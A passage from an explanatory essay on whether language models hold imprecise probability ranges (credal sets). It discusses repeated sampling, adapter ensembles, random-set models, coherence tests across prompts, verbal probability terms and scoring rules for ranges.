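Researchers can also build a probability range without asking a model to state one. They ask for a single probability several times, or ask several models, and treat the answers as members of a credal set. The lowest and highest answers become the lower and upper probabilities. This avoids one weakness of asking for a range, which is that the request itself suggests the two numbers should differ. But the method counts any disagreement among the answers as imprecision, whatever caused it.

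### From several distributions to one credal set

Suppose three runs of a model give these probabilities for the winner of an election with three candidates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Run 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Run 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Resulting range | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

The usual construction puts these distributions in the set along with every mixture of them. For $M$ distributions, the set is

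$$P=\left\{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m p_m:\ \lambda_m\ge 0,\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m=1\right\}.$$

An equal mixture of runs 1 and 3, for example, gives A and B 0.45 each and C 0.10. Mixing does not move the bounds. A mixture's probability for an event is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. For any event $E$, therefore,

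$$\underline{P}(E)=\min_m p_m(E),\qquad \overline{P}(E)=\max_m p_m(E).$$

For "A or C", the three runs give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.40, so the range is 0.40 to 0.75. This matches the range for B, as it should, since "A or C" is the negation of B. Ranges built this way always pass this check because every member is an ordinary probability distribution, so passing is no evidence that the model has a credal set. It would be some evidence if the model had stated the ranges itself.

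The mixtures can also lose something that all the members agree on. Suppose two runs both treat a coin's tosses as independent, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance. An equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss, but gives two heads in a row (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 instead of the 0.25 that independence would require. The mixture therefore makes one toss evidence about the next, although it isn't in either run.

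### Repeated runs and groups of models

Yang and colleagues also built credal sets from five runs of the same model with different random seeds, treating each run as a distinct belief. In their letter-shifting task, the resulting spread, much like the stated ranges, stayed nearly flat as the random noise increased and fell as the model saw more examples.

On real questions, the comparison depended on the model. For GPT-5, sampled spread predicted wrong answers slightly better than stated ranges did, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.862 on MMLU-Pro and 0.793 against 0.771 on AmbigQA. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled spread did worse than stated ranges on all three sets of questions. On AmbigQA its AUROC was 0.598, against 0.713 for stated ranges and 0.669 for ordinary stated confidence. This reversal would be surprising if both methods measured the width of one underlying credal set. The variation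 between runs may have different causes in the two models.

The members of the set also may not be credences in the answers at all, because the prompt asks how likely it is that an answer "would be given as a response to the question". The prompt adds that correct answers should generally get higher probabilities. But many people would answer "Sydney" if asked for the capital of Australia, so a model could expect that answer quite often while being certain that it is wrong.

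In another test on the letter-shifting task, Yang and colleagues built a set from GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini listed candidate answers, and all three models gave each one a probability. The width of the models' disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the average of their probabilities did.

This credal set represents the uncertainty of a group. If three weather forecasters give rain probabilities of exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the group's range is 0.2 to 0.8, but none of them has an imprecise opinion. A company that consults all three could adopt the range as its own view and plan accordingly, but the range would then describe the company's view, not how any forecaster thinks. The range also depends on who is in the group. Adding an incompetent forecaster may widen it even though the evidence about the weather is the same.

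### Five adapters on one frozen model

A group can also consist of variants of a single model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) made such variants with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's output while its original weights stay frozen. They trained five adapters for each of three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The five differed in size, learning rate, the parts of the network they adjusted and the random resample of the training data they learned from. The aim was to cover reasonable training choices that the data do not settle.

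The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the largest lower probability. In the election example, the largest lower probability is A's 0.30. C's upper probability is 0.25, so the system would drop C and return A and B.

One of their examples shows how a range of token probabilities can mislead. A passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question asks what they make for the event. For each adapter of Llama 3.1, the table shows the probability that its answer begins with "special" or "Special", and the total probability of the written-out answers that mean the same thing.

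| Adapter | Begins with "special" | Begins with "Special" | All answers with this meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.222 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.666 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.046 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.013 | 0.797 |

The probability of the token "special" ranges from 0.029 to 0.938 across adapters because they differ in whether they capitalize the word. Their probabilities for the meaning range from 0.776 to 0.872. The system then raises the upper probability to 1, because its search did not generate every possible answer and the missing ones might have the same meaning. Part of even the corrected range's width therefore comes from the incomplete search.

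On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 per cent of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, and was right on 90 to 98 per cent of those. On CoQA, which asks open questions about short passages, it committed on 31 to 48 per cent. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with a wrong one, the share fell to between 4 and 8 per cent. Nobody had to choose a confidence threshold to get this result, which is a practical advantage.

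The advantage may not come from keeping a set of distributions instead of averaging them. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the lower probability detected Gemma's errors with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.830, while the entropy of the five adapters' average scored 0.944 and 0.834. The credal method did better on open questions, for instance 0.833 against 0.777 on TriviaQA without a passage. But there it grouped answers by meaning, while the average used only the first token. When the credal method also used only the first token, it scored 0.706, so the gain seems to come from the grouping.

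Manchingal and colleagues also checked the multiple-choice ranges against accuracy. They grouped questions by the midpoint of the range for the chosen answer, then compared each group's accuracy with its average range. Accuracy fell inside the range in 24 of 30 groups, but the ranges were more than 0.4 wide on average, so many would have been easy to fall within. In the other six groups, accuracy was below the lower probability, and most of these were groups where the adapters were most confident. Five variants of one model can share the same mistake, and their agreement then produces a narrow range around it.

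Agreement can also come from shared training. Gemma's adapters led the system to commit to an answer on 97 per cent of harmful requests, against 38 per cent of harmless instructions. The committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals. All five adapters had inherited the same safety training, so the narrow range reflected a shared habit of refusing rather than good evidence.

Manchingal and colleagues advise reading disagreement between adapters as sensitivity to the chosen training runs, not as a complete measure of missing knowledge. The frozen model alone has only one distribution over next tokens, but the whole system, with five adapters and a rule for withholding answers, acts on a credal set. An interpretationist might attribute imprecise credences to the system, though it behaves this way because its designers wrote the rule.

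### A network that assigns probability to sets of words

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) gets a range from a single network by changing what the network outputs. An ordinary language model divides a total probability of 1 among single tokens. A random-set model can also assign part of that total to a set of tokens without dividing it among them. Suppose the candidates for "Joe likes to play ___" are "baseball" and "basketball". Assigning 0.5 to each word means they are equally likely, whereas assigning the whole 1 to the pair means only that the answer is one of the two, without specifying how likely each is.

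The amount assigned to a set $B$ is its mass, $m(B)$. The lower probability of $A$ adds up the mass of every set that lies entirely within $A$, and the upper probability adds up the mass of every set that overlaps $A$:

$$\underline{P}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B).$$

If a model puts 0.4 on {x}, 0.2 on {z} and 0.4 on the pair {x, y}, the range is 0.4 to 0.8 for x and 0 to 0.4 for y. The probability of z is exactly 0.2.

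A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, far too many for a network to handle. Mubashar and colleagues grouped similar tokens into 8,000 clusters and gave the network one output for each cluster and one for each single token. Because the network can put mass only on these sets, it can represent indecision between two words, such as "yes" and "no", only if they share a cluster.

The modified models were more accurate than ordinary ones given similar training. On the multiple-choice benchmark OpenBookQA, the modified Llama 2 scored 89.6 per cent and the ordinary one 83.2, with smaller gains for Mistral 7B and Phi-2. To test the ranges, Mubashar and colleagues paired CoQA passages with questions about other passages. The average width of the modified Llama 2's ranges rose from 0.13 to 0.28, while the entropy of the ordinary Llama 2 rose from 0.39 to 0.90. The two increases are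 about the same size relative to how much each measure varied from question to question, so range width was not much better than entropy for detecting the mismatch.

The training method also does not reward the network for representing ignorance, so a perfectly trained network would have precise probabilities even where it had seen few examples. For each set, the target is 1 if the set contains the actual next token and 0 otherwise, so the best output is the frequency with which the set contains the next token. Suppose Joe's sentence ends with "baseball" in half the training texts and "basketball" in the other half. The best outputs are then 0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. Because the outputs for the two words already add up to 1, no mass is left for the pair itself.

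Wide ranges must come from outputs that are slightly inconsistent with each other. If the inconsistency is large enough, a correction step assigns the missing mass to the set of all tokens, which raises every token's upper probability. This may happen more often with unfamiliar material, so a wide range can still be a useful warning. The range also has no effect on what the model writes. The system chooses each word using exact probabilities, which it calculates by dividing each set's mass equally among its members. In the example above, these are 0.6 for x, 0.2 for y and 0.2 for z.

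### Width can come from the number of runs

Suppose a model has a fixed credence of exactly 0.6 and reports it with normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05. The expected gap between the lowest and highest of $n$ independent reports is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-\Phi(x)^n-\left(1-\Phi(x)\right)^n\right]dx,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The results are:

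| Number of runs | Expected sampled spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

With 100 runs, the model would seem to have a credal set from about 0.47 to 0.73, although it has one credence and its reports are no noisier than before. The range widens because it runs from the lowest report to the highest, and more runs produce more extreme reports. Manchingal and colleagues prove that adding an adapter also can only widen the ranges for a fixed list of candidates. When they went from two to five adapters with Llama 3.1, the share of CoQA questions on which the system could commit to a first token fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

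Using the same number of runs makes comparisons fairer but does not identify the source of the spread. Suppose another model has a credal set from 0.3 to 0.7, and each report is a random value from that range. Five reports would have an expected spread of 0.27, the same as for a single credence with normal noise of standard deviation 0.115. With 100 reports, the expected spread would be 0.39 for the credal set and 0.58 for the noisy credence, because values from the credal set cannot go past its ends. Plotting spread against the number of runs is therefore more informative than any single width, but it is not decisive, because noise may have limits too. For example, a model that always rounds 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.7 will never produce a spread above 0.2.

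A researcher could instead report the standard deviation, which does not grow systematically with the number of runs, or discard the most extreme answers. But a credal set includes every distribution that the believer has not ruled out, and an unusual one counts as much as any other. Discarding an extreme answer makes sense only if it is noise, which is what the researcher is trying to determine.

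Sampling settings also affect these ranges. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, generated 100,000 stories with four models and five ways of choosing the next word. They scored each batch for variety in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and built what they call credal sets from the scores. These sets contain variety scores rather than probabilities for events, but the results are still a warning about ranges built from samples. Between 39 and 72 per cent of what they count as the models' epistemic uncertainty came from the method of choosing words, which a user can change without changing what the model knows.

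### One imprecise believer or several precise ones?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and different runs may reason differently about the same facts. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this contributes to the spread. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 in three areas: the risk of kidney disease from a patient's profile, who the werewolves are in a hidden-role game, and the results of social science experiments. In each area, they chose 30 cases and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning per case, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 probabilities per model in each area.

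For a given case, about half the variance in these probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The other half arose among answers that continued the same reasoning, but each of those answers also included some new reasoning, because the request for a probability told the model to reason before answering. The second half is therefore not all reporting noise, and reasoning may account for well over half the variance in total.

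The spread among sampled answers is harder to interpret when some of them share the same reasoning. If half the variance comes from differences between pieces of reasoning, 25 answers that continue from five pieces of reasoning estimate the average about as precisely as eight answers from separate runs. Sampling many answers from a single piece of reasoning would miss much of the disagreement.

We could describe the model's belief in these cases in several ways. The model may have one imprecise credence, with each piece of reasoning leading to a different member of its credal set. Each run may instead end up with a precise credence of its own. Or the model may start with a single credence, and its reasoning may be a noisy way of reporting it.

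A follow-up experiment gives some support to the description in terms of several precise believers. Smolin and Wilder collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and, after each one, asked the model for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. They estimated a single degree of belief from the judgements and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the judgements and decisions followed the same piece of reasoning, but they usually had some success when the reasoning was different. We would expect this pattern from several people with the same education who had each thought about a case separately, because they would share most of their background knowledge but act on their own conclusions.

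An agent with imprecise credences is supposed to consider its whole credal set when choosing. In these experiments, no run had access to the others' conclusions, so none could take their disagreement into account. A doctor who has not yet studied a patient's record might arrive at a probability of 20 or 40 per cent, depending on which details stand out first, but we would not usually infer that the doctor already has a credence covering the whole range from 20 to 40 per cent.

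The case for a single imprecise believer would be stronger if the disagreement persisted when a new run was given all five pieces of reasoning at once. If that run settled on one number and chose accordingly, the earlier spread would look like incomplete deliberation. If it treated several probabilities as acceptable, and adding a small bonus to one of two close options did not settle its choice, a credal set would be a better description. Researchers could also ask for a range before any reasoning and check whether it matched the numbers that separate runs later gave. A match would show that the model can anticipate the disagreement among its runs, though a precise believer might be able to do that too.

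### Looking for two kinds of uncertainty inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could show whether a single run represents ignorance differently from known chance. Machine-learning researchers usually call uncertainty due to missing knowledge "epistemic" and that due to chance "aleatoric". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, because no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50 per cent. Epistemic uncertainty differs from imprecision, since someone with a precise credence about the mystery coin also lacks knowledge about it.

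*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find the difference inside a model. It looked at single tokens in ordinary text. The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is ___" can continue in many ways, so a model should be unsure of the next word however much it knows about Swedish lakes.

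Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They counted a small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge where the large model was almost certain, and as irreducible where both were uncertain. They then trained probes to predict which kind of uncertainty was present from the small model's activations alone. A probe might have succeeded just by measuring how uncertain the small model was, so they trained separate probes on tokens with similar levels of uncertainty. They also balanced the examples so that a probe could not infer the answer from the preceding token.

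The probes reached AUROCs above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code, which suggests that they had not merely learned which topics were difficult for the small model. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They showed the small model a text followed by one of its own suggested continuations, then repeated the text and checked its new prediction. They expected the model to treat the suggestion as information and copy it if it lacked knowledge, but to remain uncertain if the sentence was open-ended. This is similar to showing someone a single head from each coin. The method worked better than chance.

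However, these labels do not separate the two coins. A larger model cannot predict the next toss of either coin, so both would count as irreducible uncertainty. The probes learned to distinguish what a larger model can predict from what it cannot, and neither model has information about the mystery coin's bias.

Dies and colleagues found more recently that equally probable claims can differ in stability. This is closer to the contrast between the coins, but it is also compatible with precise credences. Researchers could look for imprecision by changing the model's internal signal for stability without changing its signal for probability. If the model has a precise credence and maximises expected value, the change should affect how far new evidence moves its answers, but not which bets it accepts now. If the stability signal represents the width of a credal set, the change should affect both.

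## Whether probability ranges stay consistent across prompts

A credal set covers many propositions at once, so a model that has one should give compatible ranges for related events, even in separate conversations. It should also give the same range when only the wording of the question changes. Most of the evidence so far concerns single probabilities, so it supports only limited conclusions about ranges.

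### Rules that ranges must obey

The bounds for an event fix those for its negation, as in the earlier example of rain:

$$\underline{P}(X)=1-\overline{P}(\text{not }X).$$

For two events that cannot both happen,

$$\underline{P}(A)+\underline{P}(B)\le\underline{P}(A\text{ or }B).$$

This holds because whichever member of the set gives "A or B" its lowest probability still gives A and B each at least its own lower probability. Finally, if one event includes another, its lower and upper probabilities must be at least as high as the other's. For example, both must be at least as high for "it rains this week" as for "it rains on Tuesday".

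Here are two sets of ranges for a football team's next match.

| Result | Coherent ranges | Incoherent ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Draw | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Win or draw | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.8 |

The coherent ranges come from three distributions over win, draw and loss: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The lower probabilities of a win and a draw add up to only 0.5, but the lower probability of "win or draw" is 0.6, because no single distribution gives both results their lowest values. In the incoherent column, the lower probability of "win or draw" is 0.45, which breaks the rule for exclusive events because it is less than the sum of 0.5. It also conflicts with the upper probability of 0.4 for a loss, which requires a lower probability of 0.6 for "win or draw".

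Ranges can satisfy all three rules and still not fit any credal set. Suppose a model gives each of the three results a range of 0 to 0.3 and each pair of results a range of 0.7 to 1. These ranges satisfy the rules, but the probabilities of the three results can add up to at most 0.9, and they must add up to 1 because one of the results has to happen. For each stated bound, a complete check searches for a probability distribution that matches the bound exactly and stays within all the other ranges. If the search succeeds for every bound, the distributions it finds form a credal set with exactly the stated ranges.

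A model could pass even this check without having imprecise credences. Suppose it has exact credences of 0.5 in a win, 0.3 in a draw and 0.2 in a loss, and produces each range by adding and subtracting 0.1. Its range for "win or draw" is then 0.7 to 0.9, and all its ranges are consistent with each other.

### Moving answers and fixed endpoints

Rewording the question can help expose such a habit. Suppose a researcher asks two models the same question in three wordings, asking for a range in some conversations and a single number in others. The figures below are invented.

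| Wording | Single number from either model | Range from model 1 | Range from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The single numbers are equally unstable, but the ranges behave differently. Model 1 seems to have a credal set from about 0.3 to 0.7. When it has to give one number, its beliefs don't determine which, so the prompt's wording can affect the choice. Model 2 seems to make a noisy estimate and add ten points on either side, so its range moves with the estimate. The endpoints would also move if a model had no stable belief, though then its answers might have no centre that predicted anything else.

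The endpoints of a model's range are a better test of consistency than its single-number estimates, because a model with imprecise credences could always report the midpoint. A researcher would need to know how much the endpoints vary when the same prompt is repeated to judge whether a paraphrase has moved them. The paraphrases should change how the question describes the event, but not how it defines the bounds. "The lowest plausible probability" and "the lowest probability you could defend" may set different standards, so a model with a stable credal set could reasonably give different answers to each.

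A model can give steady endpoints without having a credal set. It might say "10 to 90 per cent" whenever a question looks hard, so the test also has to check that its ranges differ between questions with different evidence. A model with precise credences might also give steady endpoints, if it has a probability distribution over a coin's bias and always reports the same two percentiles. The test could still count strongly against a credal set if the endpoints moved as much across prompts as the single-probability answers.

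No published study appears to have repeated the same range questions across paraphrases, languages or answer formats.

### What rewording does to single probabilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely patients were to have conditions such as structural heart disease. They used one prompt that requested only the probability and another that also stated a penalty equal to the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. A forecaster with a single credence minimises its expected penalty by reporting that credence, so stating the penalty gives it no reason to change its answer.

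The table shows the standard deviation of repeated answers to the standard prompt and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between answers to the two prompts. Both are averages over four medical tasks.

| Model | Spread under the standard prompt | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
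| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Two independent answers that each have a standard deviation of 0.10 will typically differ by about 0.14. Noise of that size is more than enough to explain the differences for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but not for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's shift is evidence against a single credence with purely random noise. Llama could still have a stable but imprecise belief, and report a different number from its range once it is told about the penalty. Asking for ranges under both prompts would help to distinguish this possibility from the lack of a stable belief.

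Other changes in how the prompt is presented have mixed effects. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), the estimates stayed mostly stable across ordinary paraphrases but not when the same evidence was reordered. Smolin and Wilder found that differences in framing had much less effect on the most capable models.

A model can give stable answers across identical runs and still be sensitive to context. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of events such as a stock's return falling within a certain band the next day. They asked about each event in a separate session, then calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers. This profit is zero if the numbers are coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the models, the guaranteed profit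 averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, and 95 per cent of the model's answers were the same in all five runs.

Andrews and Sarkar then added an irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made GPT-OSS-120B's numbers significantly less coherent, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A study that only reran the same prompt could therefore find very steady range endpoints even if a trivial addition to the prompt would change the model's answers.

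### Whether single probabilities fit together

Two of the rules for ranges have simple versions for single numbers. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a more specific version of a claim cannot be more probable than the claim itself. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested both rules on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Freedman and Toni used GPT-4o to help write a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each of 517 uncertain claims.

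When Freedman and Toni asked GPT-4o directly for its confidence in a claim and in its negation, the two probabilities summed to more than 0.05 above or below 1 in 82 per cent of cases, and more than 0.15 above or below in 46 per cent. GPT-4o gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original only 66 per cent of the time. In that second test, they counted equal probabilities as failures and deliberately kept the two claims similar, so a model that rounded its answers could fail without contradicting itself.

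Newer models do better on some of these checks. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction in English as more probable than one of its parts. All five models tested still did badly on dose-response questions, where the probability should move in one direction as an amount increases. Between 28 and 33 per cent of their English answers went the wrong way. Across ten languages, the rate for three of the models ranged from 26 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5 in Arabic) to 47 per cent (Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese). These are error rates within each language, so they don't measure whether a model gives the same probability to the same question in different languages.

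Consistency also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models about related future events, including the same event described in different ways. Models often contradicted themselves across separate chats, but the stronger ones were mostly coherent within a single chat. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 next-day events together. A model that can see all the questions can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up. Tests meant to reveal the beliefs a model brings to each conversation should therefore ask for ranges in separate conversations.

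Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the effects of wording from more lasting contradictions in seven recent models. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's track record whether it is careful or careless. The probability that the plant will close must equal an average over the two possibilities:

$$P(X)=P(\text{careful})P(X\mid\text{careful})+P(\text{careless})P(X\mid\text{careless}).$$

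With the correct values, the weighted average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and calculated the gap between the model's direct answer and the average implied by its other answers. The gaps are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent.

For some problems, Potash asked every question in three wordings. A gap that changes sign between wordings mostly cancels out in the average, while one that stays on the same side of zero means the model's judgements contradict each other however the question is worded. To estimate the size of the part that persists across wordings, Potash squared each problem's average gap, averaged the squares over all problems, subtracted a third of the variance between wordings and took the square root. The subtraction removes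 the noise that remains in an average of three answers.

| Model | Variation between wordings | Lasting incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The lasting part was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini vary about equally with wording, but only GLM's gaps mostly cancel out, so asking several times and averaging would help more with GLM than with Gemini. Potash tested each wording only once, so the variation between wordings also includes ordinary variation between runs.

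Yamin and colleagues ran a similar check on their medical cases. They asked language models how likely a patient was to have a condition, how likely the patient was to fall into each category of another variable, and how likely the condition was in each category. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the category probabilities, should equal the overall probability. The language models' averages were typically off by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the best.

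In such a mismatch, the overall answer may be the sound one. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. Some came close to what Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' explicit probabilistic assumptions are wrong. A model could thus have a useful opinion even if it cannot state probabilities that would justify it.

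### Probabilities in words

Words such as "unlikely" can look like reports of a probability range. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to give them higher numbers. "Possible" varied most. Its average was about 51, compared with 37 in studies of people, some of whom take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near one half. Several leading models became less consistent about "possible" when they had to explain their answers, perhaps because they considered both meanings. If so, the inconsistency would come from an underspecified question and would not be evidence of an imprecise credence.

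A word may also cover a range of numbers because people use it differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines studies of human usage into one number per expression, such as 0.31 for "somewhat unlikely" and 0.12 for "very unlikely". In one of those studies, the middle half of people's answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. Each person could still have had an exact number in mind.

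In another experiment, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that expression represented. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and nearly 28 for Llama 3 8B. Llama and three other models had larger average errors than the 25 points that would result from always answering 50. Some error is unavoidable when a model uses only a few expressions, but that would account for less than 2 of GPT-5.5's 4.5 points.

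These errors would limit any comparison of ranges across answer formats. If a model gave the bounds "unlikely" and "probable" in one conversation and 0.2 and 0.7 in another, a researcher would have to translate the words before comparing them. Even with the best models, a difference of four or five points might come from the translation. The size of that difference could also depend on how the instructions are worded, and Petridis and colleagues used only one wording.

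The numbers models give for opposite probability words can add up to less than 100, which is easy to mistake for imprecision. When Petridis and colleagues asked models about such words, the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to about 91. If a model called rain "improbable" and no rain "probable", translating its words into these numbers would leave about 9 per cent unassigned, as if it had given two lower probabilities. The missing 9 per cent cannot reflect a lack of evidence about the weather, because the researchers asked only about the words and didn't describe any event.

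### Why incoherent numbers do not show imprecision

The same problem arises with numbers. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring bands of stock returns, and 0.82 to the two bands combined. These are incoherent as exact probabilities, because the combined band should get 0.78. But a combined band's lower probability can be greater than the sum of its parts' lower probabilities, so we could explain the contradiction by supposing that the model has a credal set and reports its lower bounds.

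Some credal set can fit almost any contradictory probabilities that a model gives across prompts. If a model gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for each contains both answers. A larger contradiction only requires a wider range, so the fact that a credal set fits the answers is little evidence that the model has one.

A forecaster with precise credences can also give incoherent numbers by using the scale badly. Suppose the forecaster's credences in a win, a draw and a loss are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but each reported number is a fifth closer to 0.5 than it should be. The reports are then 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 1.10, but the reports for any result and its negation still add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes a similar pattern in people's judgements: their probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but those for three or more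 exhaustive possibilities add up to more. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden quantity, expressed on mismatched scales, can sometimes explain weaker models' conflicting answers.

Some of Potash's results also suggest causes other than imprecision. Many of the problems state every probability needed for the calculation, so a model has no reason to hold an imprecise credence in the answer. DeepSeek's lasting incoherence was 0.36 on these problems and 0.19 on those that used words like "usually", though both estimates are rough. Mistakes in reasoning are a more natural explanation for the contradictions in the fully stated problems. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with 0.09 on the fully stated problems and 0.35 on the others. Imprecision could explain Gemini's higher figure, but so could inconsistency in how it turns words into numbers.

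Stated ranges would make the imprecise explanation easier to test. Suppose a model gives X a range of 0.3 to 0.5, and therefore gives not-X a range of 0.5 to 0.7. If it picks single answers from these ranges, its numbers for X and not-X must add up to between 0.8 and 1.2. In general, the total can differ from 1 by at most the width of the range. A researcher could collect the ranges first and then ask for the single numbers in separate conversations. If a model said the probability of heads for the fair coin was exactly 0.5, with no range around it, but its single numbers for heads and tails added up to 1.1, a credal set could not explain the discrepancy.

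## Why honest probability ranges are hard to reward

A model's ranges can be consistent with each other and still misreport its beliefs. The standard way to encourage honest single probabilities is to score each forecast against what happens, using a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real credence. No ordinary rule of this kind works for ranges, which limits what a model can learn about ranges from training.

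### Scoring a single probability

Suppose a forecaster says that the probability of rain is $q$. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, gives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it stays dry. A forecaster whose credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ is 0.7, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, 0.21. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 raises it to 0.22, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every credence, the honest report alone has the lowest expected penalty. The logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

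Some reasonable-looking scoring rules encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had a 0.7 probability would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 0.7 but only 0.30 from saying 1.

All these calculations use the forecaster's single credence. A forecaster whose credal set for rain runs from 0.4 to 0.6 has no single expected penalty, because each probability in the set gives a different one.

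### Some scores for ranges

We could still try to design a score that favours the honest range. The table shows the penalties for three reports under five possible scores. The reports are symmetrical around 0.5, so each penalty is the same whether or not it rains.

| Penalty | 0.4 to 0.6 | Exactly 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error of the two ends | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
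| Squared error of the end nearer the outcome | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nearer end, plus 0.4 times the width | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
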